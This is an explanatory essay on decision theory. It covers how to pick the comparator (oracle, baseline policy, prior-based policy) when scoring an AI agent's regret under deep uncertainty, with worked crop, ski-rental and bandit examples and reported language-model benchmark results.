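# What to Measure an AI Agent's Regret Against Under Deep Uncertainty

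## Regret and the question of what to measure it against

In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a decision achieved and what a comparator would have achieved in the same circumstances. A comparator, often called a "benchmark" in the literature, is a real or imagined decision-maker. It can be an omniscient oracle, which knows how things will turn out before it acts, or a person or policy that knew no more than whoever made the decision. "Regret" on its own means regret against the oracle.

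Regret in this sense is a number, not a feeling. The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed the measure in 1951 but disliked the name. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called it "loss" instead, because "regret" sounded emotional and might suggest that people always find out how much worse off their mistakes left them, which they often don't.

A developer can build an AI agent to keep its regret low, and an overseer can compute its regret afterwards to see how well it did. Both must first choose a comparator, and the choice matters most when nobody can assign probabilities to what will happen.

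Planners call that situation deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for such planners, gives a similar definition. Regret can be computed in a narrower case, where the decision-maker can list the possible states, at least roughly, but nobody knows or agrees on their probabilities. A state is one way the world might be, fixed but unknown when the agent acts.

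### A farm with no odds for the rain

Suppose a farm cooperative lets an AI agent choose its crop for the season. The year may turn out wet, ordinary or dry, and the agent has no odds for any of the three. Left to themselves, the farmers would plant maize. The harvests, in units of value to the farmers, are these:

| Crop | Wet year | Ordinary year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
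| Maize | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Rice | 20 | 3 | 0 |

If the agent knew the odds of each kind of year, it could simply plant the crop with the highest average yield. If the chances are 10% wet, 60% ordinary and 30% dry, maize yields 4.9 on average (0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 1), millet 4 and rice 3.8, so the agent should plant maize. Millet has the highest average yield if a dry year has a 70% chance and a wet one 5%, and rice does if all three kinds of year are equally likely.

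When the odds are known, the comparator also doesn't affect which crop the agent should plant. At the first set of odds, an oracle would harvest 6.8 on average, whatever the agent planted. Subtracting each crop's average from 6.8 gives average regrets of 1.9 for maize, 2.8 for millet and 3.0 for rice, which is the same ranking as before. Subtracting from the farmers' average would not change the ranking either. So an agent that maximises its average harvest plants the same crop as one that minimises its average regret, and the comparator matters only for grading them.

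Since Laplace, people have proposed assuming equal odds when none are available, but Doss-Gollin (2026) points out in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a lecture for engineering students, that this is a real assumption. The resulting choice also depends on how finely we divide the states. If we split the dry year into four kinds with identical harvests and give all six states equal weight, the best crop switches from rice to millet, although nothing on the farm has changed.

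Duplicating an existing state does not affect rules that look only at the worst case. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) studies three such rules, none of which uses a measure of likelihood, as ways for artificial agents to choose.

### Working out each rule

The simplest rule, maximin, has no comparator. The agent finds the worst harvest each crop can give and plants the crop whose worst harvest is largest. The worst harvests are 4 for millet, 1 for maize and 0 for rice, so the agent plants millet.

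Minimax regret brings in the oracle. Write *U*(*a*, *s*) for the harvest from crop *a* in state *s*. The regret of that crop in that state is

*R*(*a*, *s*) = max over all crops *a*′ of *U*(*a*′, *s*) − *U*(*a*, *s*),

and the agent picks the crop whose largest regret over all states is smallest. An oracle that knew the weather would plant rice in a wet year and get 20, maize in an ordinary year and get 6, and millet in a dry year and get 4. Subtracting each harvest from the oracle's harvest in the same column gives the regrets:

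| Crop | Wet year | Ordinary year | Dry year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 16 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Maize | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Rice | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

So the agent plants rice, the crop that maximin ranks last. Measured against an oracle, millet has the largest possible regret of any crop, because it could yield 4 units in a year that could have given 20. It looked safe when the agent considered only each crop's worst harvest.

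The competitive ratio is the agent's result divided by the oracle's, taken in the worst case. Minimax regret uses the difference between the two results instead. Computer scientists use the competitive ratio to judge algorithms that must act before they have seen all their input. (Some authors invert the fraction and look for the smallest value.) Millet's worst ratio is in a wet year, when it yields 4/20, or 0.2, of what the oracle gets. Maize's worst ratio is 1/4, or 0.25, in a dry year. Rice yields nothing in a dry year, so its worst ratio is 0. An agent that wants the best guaranteed fraction plants maize, which narrowly beats millet.

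The agent's regret can instead be measured against the farmers, who have no forecast either. Their habit of planting maize is a baseline policy, meaning a fixed comparator with the same information as the agent. Millet falls short of maize by 6 in a wet year and by 2 in an ordinary one, and beats it by 3 in a dry one, so its worst shortfall is 6. Rice beats maize by 10 in a wet year, but falls short by 3 in an ordinary year and by 1 in a dry one, so its worst shortfall is 3. Copying the baseline always gives a shortfall of zero, so the agent plants maize again, this time for a reason unrelated to the oracle.

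The phrase "baseline regret" has another meaning in the planning literature. Doss-Gollin uses it to mean the gap between an action's result in one scenario and the same action's average result over all scenarios. That gap measures bad luck and involves no other decision-maker.

### How far the numbers carry the answer

Minimax regret favours rice only because the table includes a wet year. If the agronomists decide that a wet year is impossible and remove that column, the largest regrets become 2 for millet, 3 for maize and 4 for rice, so minimax regret favours millet. Worst-case rules need no probabilities for the listed states, but someone still has to choose which states to list, and leaving one out is much like giving it a probability of zero. Doss-Gollin calls the claim that such methods avoid probabilities "at best, incomplete", which seems right.

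The units matter too. Maximin uses only the order of the outcomes, such as 4 being better than 1 and 1 being better than 0. Minimax regret and the competitive ratio also depend on the sizes of the gaps. If an empty barn means hunger, the farmers might value it at −20 instead of 0. Rice would then have a regret of 24 in a dry year, and minimax regret would recommend maize, whose largest regret is 10. Anyone who finds the original recommendation of rice reckless may really be objecting to valuing an empty barn at 0.

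*Control of Conservatism for Robust Optimization by Adjustable Regret* (Lan, 2023) reports that across applications maximin usually gives the most cautious decisions, followed by the competitive ratio and then by regret measured as a difference. It also shows that all three are cases of one rule with an adjustable number, β. The rule multiplies the oracle's result by β, subtracts the agent's result, and chooses the action for which this figure is smallest in the worst state. When β is 0, the oracle's result drops out and the rule is maximin, and when β is 1, it is minimax regret. The rule matches the competitive ratio at a value in between that depends on the problem, which on the farm is 0.25. As β increases, the agent plants millet until about 0.19, then maize until about 0.63, and rice from there on.

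*On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) also gives a four-option table in which the rules disagree, as in the farm example. The options yield 60 or 10, 40 or 20, 30 or 21, and 70 or 1, depending on the state. Minimax regret selects the first option, the competitive ratio the second, and maximin the third.

The rules can also agree. Doss-Gollin works through a choice between a low, a medium and a high dike when nobody knows how far the sea will rise. In millions of dollars, the net benefits under low, medium and high sea-level rise are 9, 2 and −6 for the low dike, 3, 4 and 1 for the medium one, and −2, 3 and 8 for the high one. The medium dike has the best worst case (1) and the lowest maximum regret (7, against 14 for the low dike and 11 for the high one). Averaging with equal weights ranks the high dike first. The rules can disagree only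 because no dike is best under every sea level. If one were, they would all select it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) showed that any pattern of choices an agent could produce by following one of the three rules, it could also produce by following either of the others with a different table of payoffs. An observer who sees only the agent's choices, and not its payoffs, therefore cannot tell whether the agent measures itself against an oracle or uses no comparator at all. A dispute about comparators makes sense only after the parties have agreed on the payoffs.

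### From Wald to Savage to the planners

The worst-case approach came before regret. In a 1939 paper, the mathematician Abraham Wald treated hypothesis testing and estimation, the two main problems of statistics, as cases of one general decision problem and defined the minimax decision rule for it, according to MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*. Wald's rule makes the largest loss as small as possible. Loss here is income with the sign reversed, so on a table of payoffs the rule becomes maximin, which picks the option whose worst payoff is highest.

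Savage redefined loss as the difference between what a person gets and what the same person would have got by acting with certain knowledge of the state. Savage took little credit for this, since Wald had considered the typical problem to be one in which the best available income is zero in every state, and in such problems their two rules coincide. Where the rules differ, Savage thought Wald's version "utterly untenable" for statistics, and gave the example of a ladder.

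The ladder may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 unit either way. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin, the owner replaces it, which is reasonable. But now suppose the owner can first run a free test that is wrong one time in ten. If the ladder is defective, an owner who trusts the test loses 1.9 units on average (1 unit nine times in ten, and 10 units one time in ten). That is worse than the certain loss of 1, so under maximin the owner ignores the test and replaces the ladder. The same is true for any test that is less than perfect. Minimising the largest regret gives a more sensible answer. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, the difference between losing 1 and gaining 1. Trusting the test has an average regret of only 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound, so the owner uses the test.

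Savage also let the decision-maker choose at random, which lowers the maximum regret a little. In the farm example, an agent that planted rice with probability 0.8 and millet with probability 0.2 would face an average regret of at most 3.2, compared with 4 for rice alone. In the crop table, the agent must name a single crop.

Savage was not a firm believer in minimax regret. The rule's best defence, on Savage's account, is that its user can tell a critic with a rival proposal that the most this choice can lose is a stated amount, while the critic's could lose many times that. This reply is strong when the stated amount is small compared with what the alternatives could lose. In other cases the rule can look silly. In the 1950s, almost anyone would have gladly bet that American cars would still use the internal combustion engine in 1970. But a follower of minimax regret who was offered an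 even bet that cars would have given it up by then should toss a coin to decide whether to accept. By the preface to the second edition, dated 1971, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and had gone over fully to personal probabilities.

Other people kept the rule and used it. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for RAND, had already compared several such rules by the axioms they satisfy. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) note that RAND's policy analysts often used Savage's rule, and recommend it for elected officials who may have to justify their decisions after the fact. In practice, oracle regret arises because the people who review a decision usually know how things turned out. In economics, Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, dates the present wave of work to a 2004 paper by Charles Manski and describes regret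 against an oracle as the mainstream way to score a method for recommending policies. That oracle knows how well each policy would do on average in the population, but not every future event.

Opocher admits that regret is hard to interpret and suggests thinking of it as compensation. If the policymaker had to compensate people for every wrong decision, worst-case regret would be the most the policymaker could owe. On the farm, if the agent's developer had to compensate the farmers for any shortfall from the best possible crop, the developer would owe at most 4 units for planting rice and 10 for planting maize. If the developer had to compensate them only for any shortfall from what their own habit would have given them, it would owe at most 3 units for rice and nothing for maize.

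### One harvest, two verdicts

Suppose the agent plants maize, the year turns out wet, and the harvest is 10 units. An auditor who compares this with the oracle's 20 units finds a regret of 10, the largest that maize can have in any year, but one who compares it with what the farmers would have harvested finds no shortfall.

Or suppose the agent plants rice, the year is dry, and the barn is empty. The regret is 4, so the first auditor has to call this a smaller mistake than the 10 units of maize. The second auditor calls it a larger one, because the shortfall is 1 for the empty barn and 0 for the maize.

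The choice of comparator changes what the agent does as well as how it is graded. Given the same table and the same ignorance about the rain, an agent built to keep its largest regret against the oracle small plants rice, while one built never to fall far short of the farmers plants maize. Someone therefore has to choose the comparator before the agent plants anything, starting with how much the comparator may know. An oracle has information that no agent on the farm could have had, so part of any regret against it may have been unavoidable.

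## Deciding what the comparator may know

In the crop table the agent chose once, so the state was all an oracle needed to know. Most agents act repeatedly, and a comparator can then know some things but not others, such as the climate but not next year's weather.

Suppose the agent plants for three years, which turn out wet, ordinary and dry. Each year is a separate draw from a climate with a 10% chance of a wet year, 60% of an ordinary one and 30% of a dry one, although nobody on the farm knows those odds. The agent follows maximin, plants millet every time and harvests 12 units. Five comparators would have done as follows over the same three years:

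| Comparator | What it knows | What it plants | Harvest | Agent's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather oracle | The weather in every coming year | Rice, maize, millet | 30 | 18 |
| Climate oracle | The true odds, but not the weather | Maize each year | 17 | 5 |
| Best single crop in hindsight | The weather in all three years, but it must plant one crop throughout | Rice each year | 23 | 11 |
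| Best policy from a stated prior | What the agent knows, plus assumed odds to start from (here, equal odds) | Rice each year | 23 | 11 |
| The farmers | What the agent knows | Maize each year | 17 | 5 |

A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with before seeing any evidence. The equal-odds planner revises its prior after each harvest, but the wet first year makes rice look better, so the planner never switches away from rice.

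The list runs roughly from most to least informed, but a better-informed comparator can still harvest less. The climate oracle knows more than the equal-odds planner but harvests 6 units less here, because one of the three years was wet when the chance of a wet year was only one in ten. Over many runs the climate oracle harvests more, since maize has a higher average yield than rice in this climate. Only the weather oracle harvests at least as much as every other comparator in every run.

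### For and against each comparator

The weather oracle needs no prior and doesn't reproduce anyone's mistakes. An auditor who knows what each crop would have yielded can compute the oracle's harvest from the record alone. But regret measured against the oracle includes losses from bad luck as well as from ignorance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared people, language models and standard algorithms on two games of repeated choice. In a game with two options, they measured regret against the option with the higher average payoff. In a game with four options, whose averages drifted over 300 rounds, they measured it against whichever option happened to pay most in each round. If all four options had the same average, no choice could be a mistake, but at this game's noise level every player would still fall about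 2 points short per round, because the comparator is always the highest of four payoffs. The score can still rank players who face the same payoffs, and people did best, but its absolute size is much harder to interpret.

Comparing an agent with the climate oracle removes luck from its average regret and leaves the loss from not knowing the odds. Researchers can compute this benchmark in a simulation, where they set the odds themselves, but not on a real farm, where nobody knows the true odds. Mathematicians sometimes call the weather oracle a prophet and the climate oracle a philosopher.

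Choosing the best single crop in hindsight uses knowledge the farmer didn't have, but doesn't allow switching crops between years. This standard requires no probabilities, and some learning algorithms have an average shortfall against it that shrinks towards zero over a long run, so an agent can realistically aim to match it. It becomes a poor standard when the right action keeps changing. If wet and dry years alternated, planting rice every year would yield 20 units every two years. A farmer who noticed the pattern and switched crops could get 24, and would have negative regret.

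The best policy under a stated prior uses only the evidence the agent has, so an agent's shortfall against it can't be blamed on missing evidence, though it can be blamed on limited computing power, since the number of policies that adapt to what they observe grows exponentially with the number of steps. The larger objection to this comparator is that someone has to state the prior.

Using a real policy or person as the comparator requires no prior, because the auditor can ask the farmers what they would have planted. But the farmers may farm badly, and an agent that copies them will have a shortfall of zero even though it repeats their mistakes. The farmers may also know things that the agent doesn't, which is a particular worry when the comparator is a human expert.

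### An oracle that knows only how good the evidence is

A comparator can also know more than the agent about the evidence without knowing the true state. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a decision-maker who must form a belief about which of two states is true, using signals of unknown reliability. The comparator, called the "Oracle", sees the same signals and knows how reliable they are, but doesn't know the state. Regret is the distance between the decision-maker's belief and the Oracle's, measured, for instance, by the squared difference.

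Suppose the farm gets one forecast of a wet year. Wet and not wet were equally likely beforehand, and the forecaster's accuracy could be anything from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. The Oracle knows the accuracy, so it gives a wet year a probability of 1/2 if the forecaster is guessing and 1 if the forecaster is perfect. An agent that settles on 3/4 has a regret of (1/4)² = 1/16 in both cases, and any other probability would give it a larger worst-case regret.

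If the comparator knows the state, its belief is always exactly right, so the agent's regret is its own squared error. The worst case is then a forecaster who guesses, and the agent does best to ignore the forecast and stay at 1/2. Maximin gives the same answer, which is why Che and colleagues rejected it. The agent therefore uses the forecast only when its comparator knows less.

Even this Oracle knows how reliable the source is, which the agent may never find out. Che and colleagues prove that the agent's worst-case regret stays above zero however many signals it sees. The worst case for *n* signals is a source that may be pure noise or may be slightly more accurate than a coin toss, by a margin proportional to 1/√*n*. If the reliability is fixed and better than a coin toss, the agent eventually learns the state, but its error shrinks like *e*^(−*C*√*n*) for some constant *C*, while the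 Oracle's shrinks exponentially in *n*. With enough signals, the agent always gives the evidence too little weight.

### Splitting regret into two parts

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) shows how to separate the unavoidable part of an agent's regret from the rest. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, but the argument also works for the crop table.

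Choose a prior over the states and work out three average results under it: *O* for the oracle, *B* for the best equally informed policy and *A* for the agent. The agent's expected regret against the oracle is *O* − *A*. Adding and subtracting *B* gives

*O* − *A* = (*O* − *B*) + (*B* − *A*).

The term *O* − *B* is unavoidable regret, which even the best equally informed policy would suffer. The term *B* − *A* is avoidable regret, which the agent suffers only because its policy is worse than the best one. Neither can be negative. An oracle could always copy the best equally informed policy, and no equally informed agent can beat that policy on average. In the notation of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the identity is

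*L*(π, β) = *L*(π\*(β), β) + *R*(π, β),

where β is the prior, π is the agent's policy, π\*(β) is the best policy for that prior, *L* is expected regret against the oracle, and *R* is the shortfall against π\*(β).

If the three kinds of year in the crop table are equally likely, the oracle averages (20 + 6 + 4)/3 = 10. An agent without a forecast does best by planting rice, which averages 23/3 = 7.67. Maize averages 17/3 = 5.67, so its expected regret is 4.33, of which 2.33 is unavoidable and 2.00 avoidable. The table gives this split for every crop, both for equal odds and for a prior of 10% wet, 60% ordinary and 30% dry.

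| Crop | Unavoidable, equal odds | Avoidable, equal odds | Unavoidable, 10/60/30 | Avoidable, 10/60/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 2.33 | 3.67 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| Maize | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Rice | 2.33 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.10 |

The farmers can use this split to decide what to fix. With equal odds, a perfect forecast would be worth 2.33 units a year to a farm that already plants the best crop, so the farmers could reduce that part of the regret by buying better forecasts, but not a better agent. They could eliminate the 2.00 by having the agent plant rice. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest using avoidable regret to measure what an agent loses by starting from the wrong prior or computing its policy only approximately.

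The split works on average but can look odd for a single harvest. In an ordinary year, maize beats rice by 3 units, so an auditor who applies the formula to that year alone finds an avoidable regret of −3.

### When nobody will state a prior

Planting maize has 2 units of avoidable regret under one prior and none under the other, and under deep uncertainty nobody can say which figure is right.

One response is to compare the agent with the best policy for each possible prior and report the largest shortfall. This gives exactly the same number as comparing the agent with an oracle, even though each of these policies knows only a prior and not the weather.

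To see why, take maize, whose largest regret against the oracle is 10 and occurs in a wet year. One possible prior gives a wet year a probability of 1. The best policy for that prior plants rice, as the oracle would, and beats maize by 10, so the largest shortfall is at least 10. It also can't be more than 10. Under any prior, avoidable regret is at most the expected regret against the oracle, because the unavoidable part is never negative. That expected regret is an average of the regrets in the separate states, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is 10.

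Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the same argument works for any policy and any list of states, provided that the priors include every one that puts all its probability on a single state. A policy that starts with all its probability on the true state is an oracle, so minimising the worst case over all priors makes the agent choose rice again, with a worst case of 4.

One option is to restrict the priors. Suppose the agronomists can't agree on the odds but do agree that each kind of year has at least a 20% chance. Rice is then the best crop, or tied for best, under every remaining prior, so its avoidable regret is always zero. The largest avoidable regret is 5.2 for maize and 8.6 for millet. If they instead agree only that a wet year has at most a 10% chance, the largest avoidable regret is 2.4 for millet, 3 for maize and 4 for rice, so the agent should plant millet. People may find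 it easier to agree on bounds than on exact odds, but the choice of crop can still depend on which bounds they pick.

Another solution is to fix the comparator in advance. The farmers plant maize whatever prior an auditor holds, so they never turn into an oracle. Che and colleagues take an intermediate approach, in which the Oracle may know anything about the reliability of the signals but starts from the same fixed odds for the two states as the decision-maker.

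One measure of unavoidable regret, the smallest average regret that a policy can guarantee in every state, needs no agreed prior. In the farm example it is 3.2, which the random mix of rice and millet achieves. If a wet year has a 20% chance and a dry year 80%, the oracle averages 7.2 and the best equally informed policy averages 4, so the unavoidable regret under that prior is also 3.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when the states and actions are finite and the agent may randomise, the smallest regret that a policy can guarantee always equals the unavoidable regret under the least favourable prior.

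An auditor can use this without choosing any odds. An agent that plants maize risks a regret of 10 in a wet year. It could have limited its average regret to 3.2 without knowing anything about the weather, so it is fair to hold the difference of 6.8 against it.

### Language models choosing among unknown payoffs

Researchers often test agents on bandit tasks, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. They usually measure regret against the option with the highest average payoff, and many also run a standard learning algorithm on the same task. The algorithm's regret is a rough estimate of how much of the agent's regret is unavoidable.

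Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three language models ten turns to choose among three options. In the simplest version, the options always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25 units. Choosing the worst option every turn loses 500 units relative to choosing the best. The standard algorithm, UCB1, picks the option with the highest total of average reward so far plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It lost 75 units, or 0.15 of the maximum loss, which is exactly the loss from trying each option once (0 + 25 + 50).

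When the options had random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored 0.15 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo-3.1 32B scored 0.29 when the prompt described a bandit problem, and 0.47 when it described fields to plant or clothes to recommend. These scores all measure how far each model fell short of the best option. But measured against UCB1, Gemini lost nothing, and OLMo's 0.47 on the farm consists of 0.15 for finding out which field was best and 0.32 for its own poor choices. On average, OLMo tried fewer than half of the fields.

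A policy could do better than UCB1 if it knew that the payoffs were 75, 50 and 25, but not which option had which. It could stop exploring as soon as it had identified the best option, and would lose only 37.5 units on average, half as much as UCB1. Neither the models nor UCB1 had that information, so UCB1's loss of 75 units seems the fairer estimate of unavoidable regret here. But even in a task this small, the estimate depends on a prior.

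Austin and colleagues also gave the options meaningful names. When the best option was named "Highest Reward", Qwen3 lost almost nothing and easily beat UCB1. UCB1 can't use the names, so it was no longer an equally informed comparator. With the names of the best and worst options swapped, OLMo chose the worst clothes on all ten turns of every run, for a score of 1.00, while Gemini scored 0.22. The study used only ten runs per condition and limited Qwen3 and OLMo to very short reasoning, so the precise figures deserve less weight than the pattern.

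Avoidable regret also depends on which algorithm serves as the standard. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small and now old model, on 500 rounds of a bandit task. The model's regret was 90.0 when it always gave its most likely answer and 28.7 with the paper's method for making it explore. A version of UCB had a regret of 17.6, and Thompson sampling, which chooses by drawing at random from its current beliefs about each option, had 25.7. The improved agent's avoidable regret is therefore 11.1 measured against UCB and 3.0 measured against Thompson sampling.

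It helps to check that an agent can avoid the regret that an auditor calls avoidable. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model repeatedly chose among other agents of varying quality. Its regret was 20.0, against 9.8 for UCB1. Giving the model the UCB formula lowered its regret to 13.5, and giving it the computed scores lowered it to 9.9. The excess regret came almost entirely from not carrying out a good exploration strategy, which the model could do once the scores were computed for it.

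Sometimes researchers can compute the best equally informed policy exactly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has between 2 and 15 presses to find the 90% button. All four buttons are equally likely to be the right one at the start, so the prior is not in dispute. The best possible policy finds the right button in 67.8% of games, while people and the best language models found it in about 61%. An oracle that knew the right button would choose it every time, so people fell about 39 points short of the oracle. About 32 of those points were unavoidable, since even the best policy falls that far short, and the other 7 or so were avoidable.

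Avoidable regret can be split further into regret from a wrong probability estimate and regret from an action that doesn't fit the estimate. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both parts by comparing models with an ideal decision-maker who has the same set of past cases. Each model estimated the probability of an outcome in a new case and, separately, chose an action given the penalties for being wrong. On the easiest problems, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no regret when they could reason first, and as the problems got harder, their regret came mainly from wrong estimates.

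Even this comparator had the advantage of information missing from the prompt, namely that the probability depended only on how many features of a case were present. When Sun and colleagues scored the same problems under a different rule, based on which particular features were present, the models' regret fell. Some of the apparent error may therefore have come from a reasonable guess about the rule.

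These tasks are all much simpler than running a business. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which an agent competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers whose preferences are hidden. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, earned $2,976. That was only 32% of what an oracle would have earned knowing every customer's preferences and the offer it had to beat, but about twice the $1,426 earned by Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm.

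Both comparisons have flaws. Thompson sampling learned only whether each of its offers had won, while the language models also saw the winning product and price, so some of their lead may have come from better evidence. The oracle's profit depended on the agent, because rival sellers cut their prices after losing a sale, so a stronger agent left less profit for the oracle to find. The oracle could have earned about $9,300 in the market that Opus 4.6 faced and about $11,000 in the market that GPT-5.4 faced without reasoning. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recomputed the oracle's profit using typical rival offers across all the models. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped the top two places, and the rest of the top seven kept their order.

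## Scoring by difference or by ratio

Claude Opus 4.6's 32% in the pricing market is a ratio; as a difference, the same result is a shortfall of about $6,300 against the oracle. If several agents face the same oracle result, both scores rank them in the same order, since a higher profit means a smaller gap and a larger fraction. The rankings can differ when the oracle's result varies from state to state and the agent has to guard against the worst state. In the farm example, this variation put rice ahead on one score and maize ahead on the other.

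### An optimum that has seen every request

The competitive ratio comes from work on online algorithms, which must respond to each request as it arrives. *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (Sleator and Tarjan, 1985) compared such algorithms with an offline optimum, an omniscient oracle that sees the whole sequence of requests in advance and serves it at the lowest possible cost. This method is now called competitive analysis. The ratio divides the algorithm's cost by the optimum's, so it is at least 1, and smaller is better.

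One of their problems concerns a list that a program searches from the front. Finding the fifth item counts as five steps, and the program may then move that item forward without adding to the count. The move-to-front rule puts it first, while the transpose rule moves it up one place. Earlier researchers had assumed that requests arrive independently with fixed probabilities, and on that assumption transpose takes no more steps on average than move-to-front. In practice, move-to-front did much better.

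Sleator and Tarjan proved that move-to-front never takes more than twice as many steps as the offline optimum, whatever the requests. Transpose has no such limit. Suppose requests alternate between the last two items in a list of 100. Transpose swaps the two each time, so every request takes 100 steps. Move-to-front brings both to the front, and each request after that takes 2. Real requests often cluster like this, but an analysis that assumes independent draws doesn't account for it.

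### When to stop renting skis

MIT's *Competitive Analysis* (2006), a set of class notes, works through the standard small example, ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10. The agent doesn't know how many days the skiing will last, so it can choose only when to stop renting and buy. The oracle knows the length of the season and pays 1 a day or 10 in total, whichever is less.

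An agent that buys on day *i* has already paid *i* − 1 in rent, so it pays *i* + 9 in all. The worst case is that the season ends that same day. If *i* is 10 or less, the oracle would have paid *i*, which gives a ratio of (*i* + 9)/*i* and a regret of 9. If *i* is more than 10, the oracle would have paid 10, which gives a ratio of (*i* + 9)/10 and a regret of *i* − 1.

| Day of purchase | Worst ratio | Worst regret |
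|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 9 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Never | No limit | No limit |

Among plans without randomness, only buying on day 10 achieves the best ratio, 1.9. By difference, buying on any of the first ten days is equally good. An agent that buys skis on the first morning and breaks a leg that afternoon wastes 9, as does one that rents for nine days, buys on the tenth and then breaks a leg. By ratio, the first agent did far worse, because it paid ten times what it needed to, while the second paid less than twice.

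Randomising helps under both scores. If the agent buys on day 5 with probability 0.39 and on day 10 otherwise, its expected cost is at most 1.70 times the oracle's. When time is continuous, the best possible mix of days achieves a ratio of *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58. MIT credits this result to a 1990 paper by Anna Karlin and colleagues. With whole days and a price of 10, the best ratio is slightly lower, at 1.54. The best mix for regret lowers the worst expected regret from 9 to about 3.5. Under that mix, the agent buys on the first day with a probability of 39%, compared with 6% under the best mix for the ratio. So once the agent may randomise, the tie disappears and minimax regret favours buying early.

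All these randomised figures are for an oblivious adversary, which may know the agent's probabilities but must fix the length of the season before the agent randomly picks a day to buy. *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) also describes an adversary that watches the agent's draws and responds to them. Randomising gives no advantage against such an adversary if the adversary also pays only what the oracle would have paid. In ski rental, it would end the season on the day the agent bought, and the ratio would rise back to at least 1.9. The oblivious assumption fits a season ended by a broken leg, but it might not fit a competitor that watches the agent's purchases.

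### Scale, fixed sums and long runs

Multiplying every payoff in one state by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose a glut in wet years cuts the price of every crop to a tenth of its usual level. The wet-year harvests are then worth 0.4 for millet, 1 for maize and 2 for rice. Scoring by ratio still selects maize, but minimax regret switches from rice to millet, because wet-year regrets are now a tenth of their former size.

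Adding the same amount to every payoff in a state leaves regret unchanged but can change the ratios. If the farmers receive a flat 10 units a year from renting out a barn, no crop's regret changes, since the oracle gets the rent too. But the worst ratios become 0.47 for millet, 0.67 for maize and 0.71 for rice, so an agent that uses the ratio plants rice instead of maize. Anyone who uses a ratio therefore has to decide what counts as a payoff of zero.

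Ratios work well when the scale of the problem is unknown. An example from MIT is a robot facing an endless wall with one door, at an unknown distance to the left or right. The robot can walk 1 unit one way and return, then 2 units the other way and return, doubling the distance each time. It never walks more than nine times the distance to the door, and no plan without randomness guarantees less. Tripling the distance each time raises the limit to ten. Minimax regret can't rank the plans here, because the door can be any distance away. The extra distance a plan might walk therefore has no limit, and every plan has the same infinite worst case.

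Differences work better than ratios when the losses come out of one budget. Suppose a purchasing agent spends 10 on a job that could have cost 1, and 1,100 on a job that could have cost 1,000. The ratios are 10 and 1.1, so someone who looks only at the worst ratio will fix the small job first, though the large one wasted eleven times as much money.

### Dividing by almost nothing

The ratio is unreliable when the oracle's result is close to zero, because a tiny difference in yield can then change the agent's choice. Suppose the agronomists add a locust year to the crop table, in which millet yields 0.1 and maize and rice yield nothing. The worst ratio for maize falls from 0.25 to 0, so an agent that uses the ratio switches from maize to millet, whose worst ratio is still 0.2. Minimax regret still selects rice, because no crop's regret in a locust year can exceed 0.1.

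If nothing grows in a locust year, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Brafman and Tennenholtz avoid this by assuming that all values are above zero. When the results are costs, the usual remedy is a fixed allowance. Under Albers's definition, an algorithm has a ratio of *c* if its cost is never more than *c* times the oracle's plus a constant that does not depend on the requests. Without that constant, one unlucky request could rule out any finite ratio when the oracle's cost is zero. But over a short task, the allowance can be large enough to hide the differences between strategies. In ski rental, an allowance of 9 gives every purchase day from 1 to 10 a perfect ratio of 1, the same tie that minimax regret produces. MIT's figure of 1.9 uses the strict definition, which has no allowance.

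A designer may not have to settle on a single score. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) studies a seller who knows only the average and maximum that buyers are willing to pay. It derives the best pricing rule for worst-case revenue, regret and ratio separately, then scores each rule on the other two measures. In the least favourable cases, the rule built for regret achieved only 45% of the best guaranteed revenue and 44% of the best ratio. The rule built for the ratio did better, with 93% on regret and 68% on revenue.

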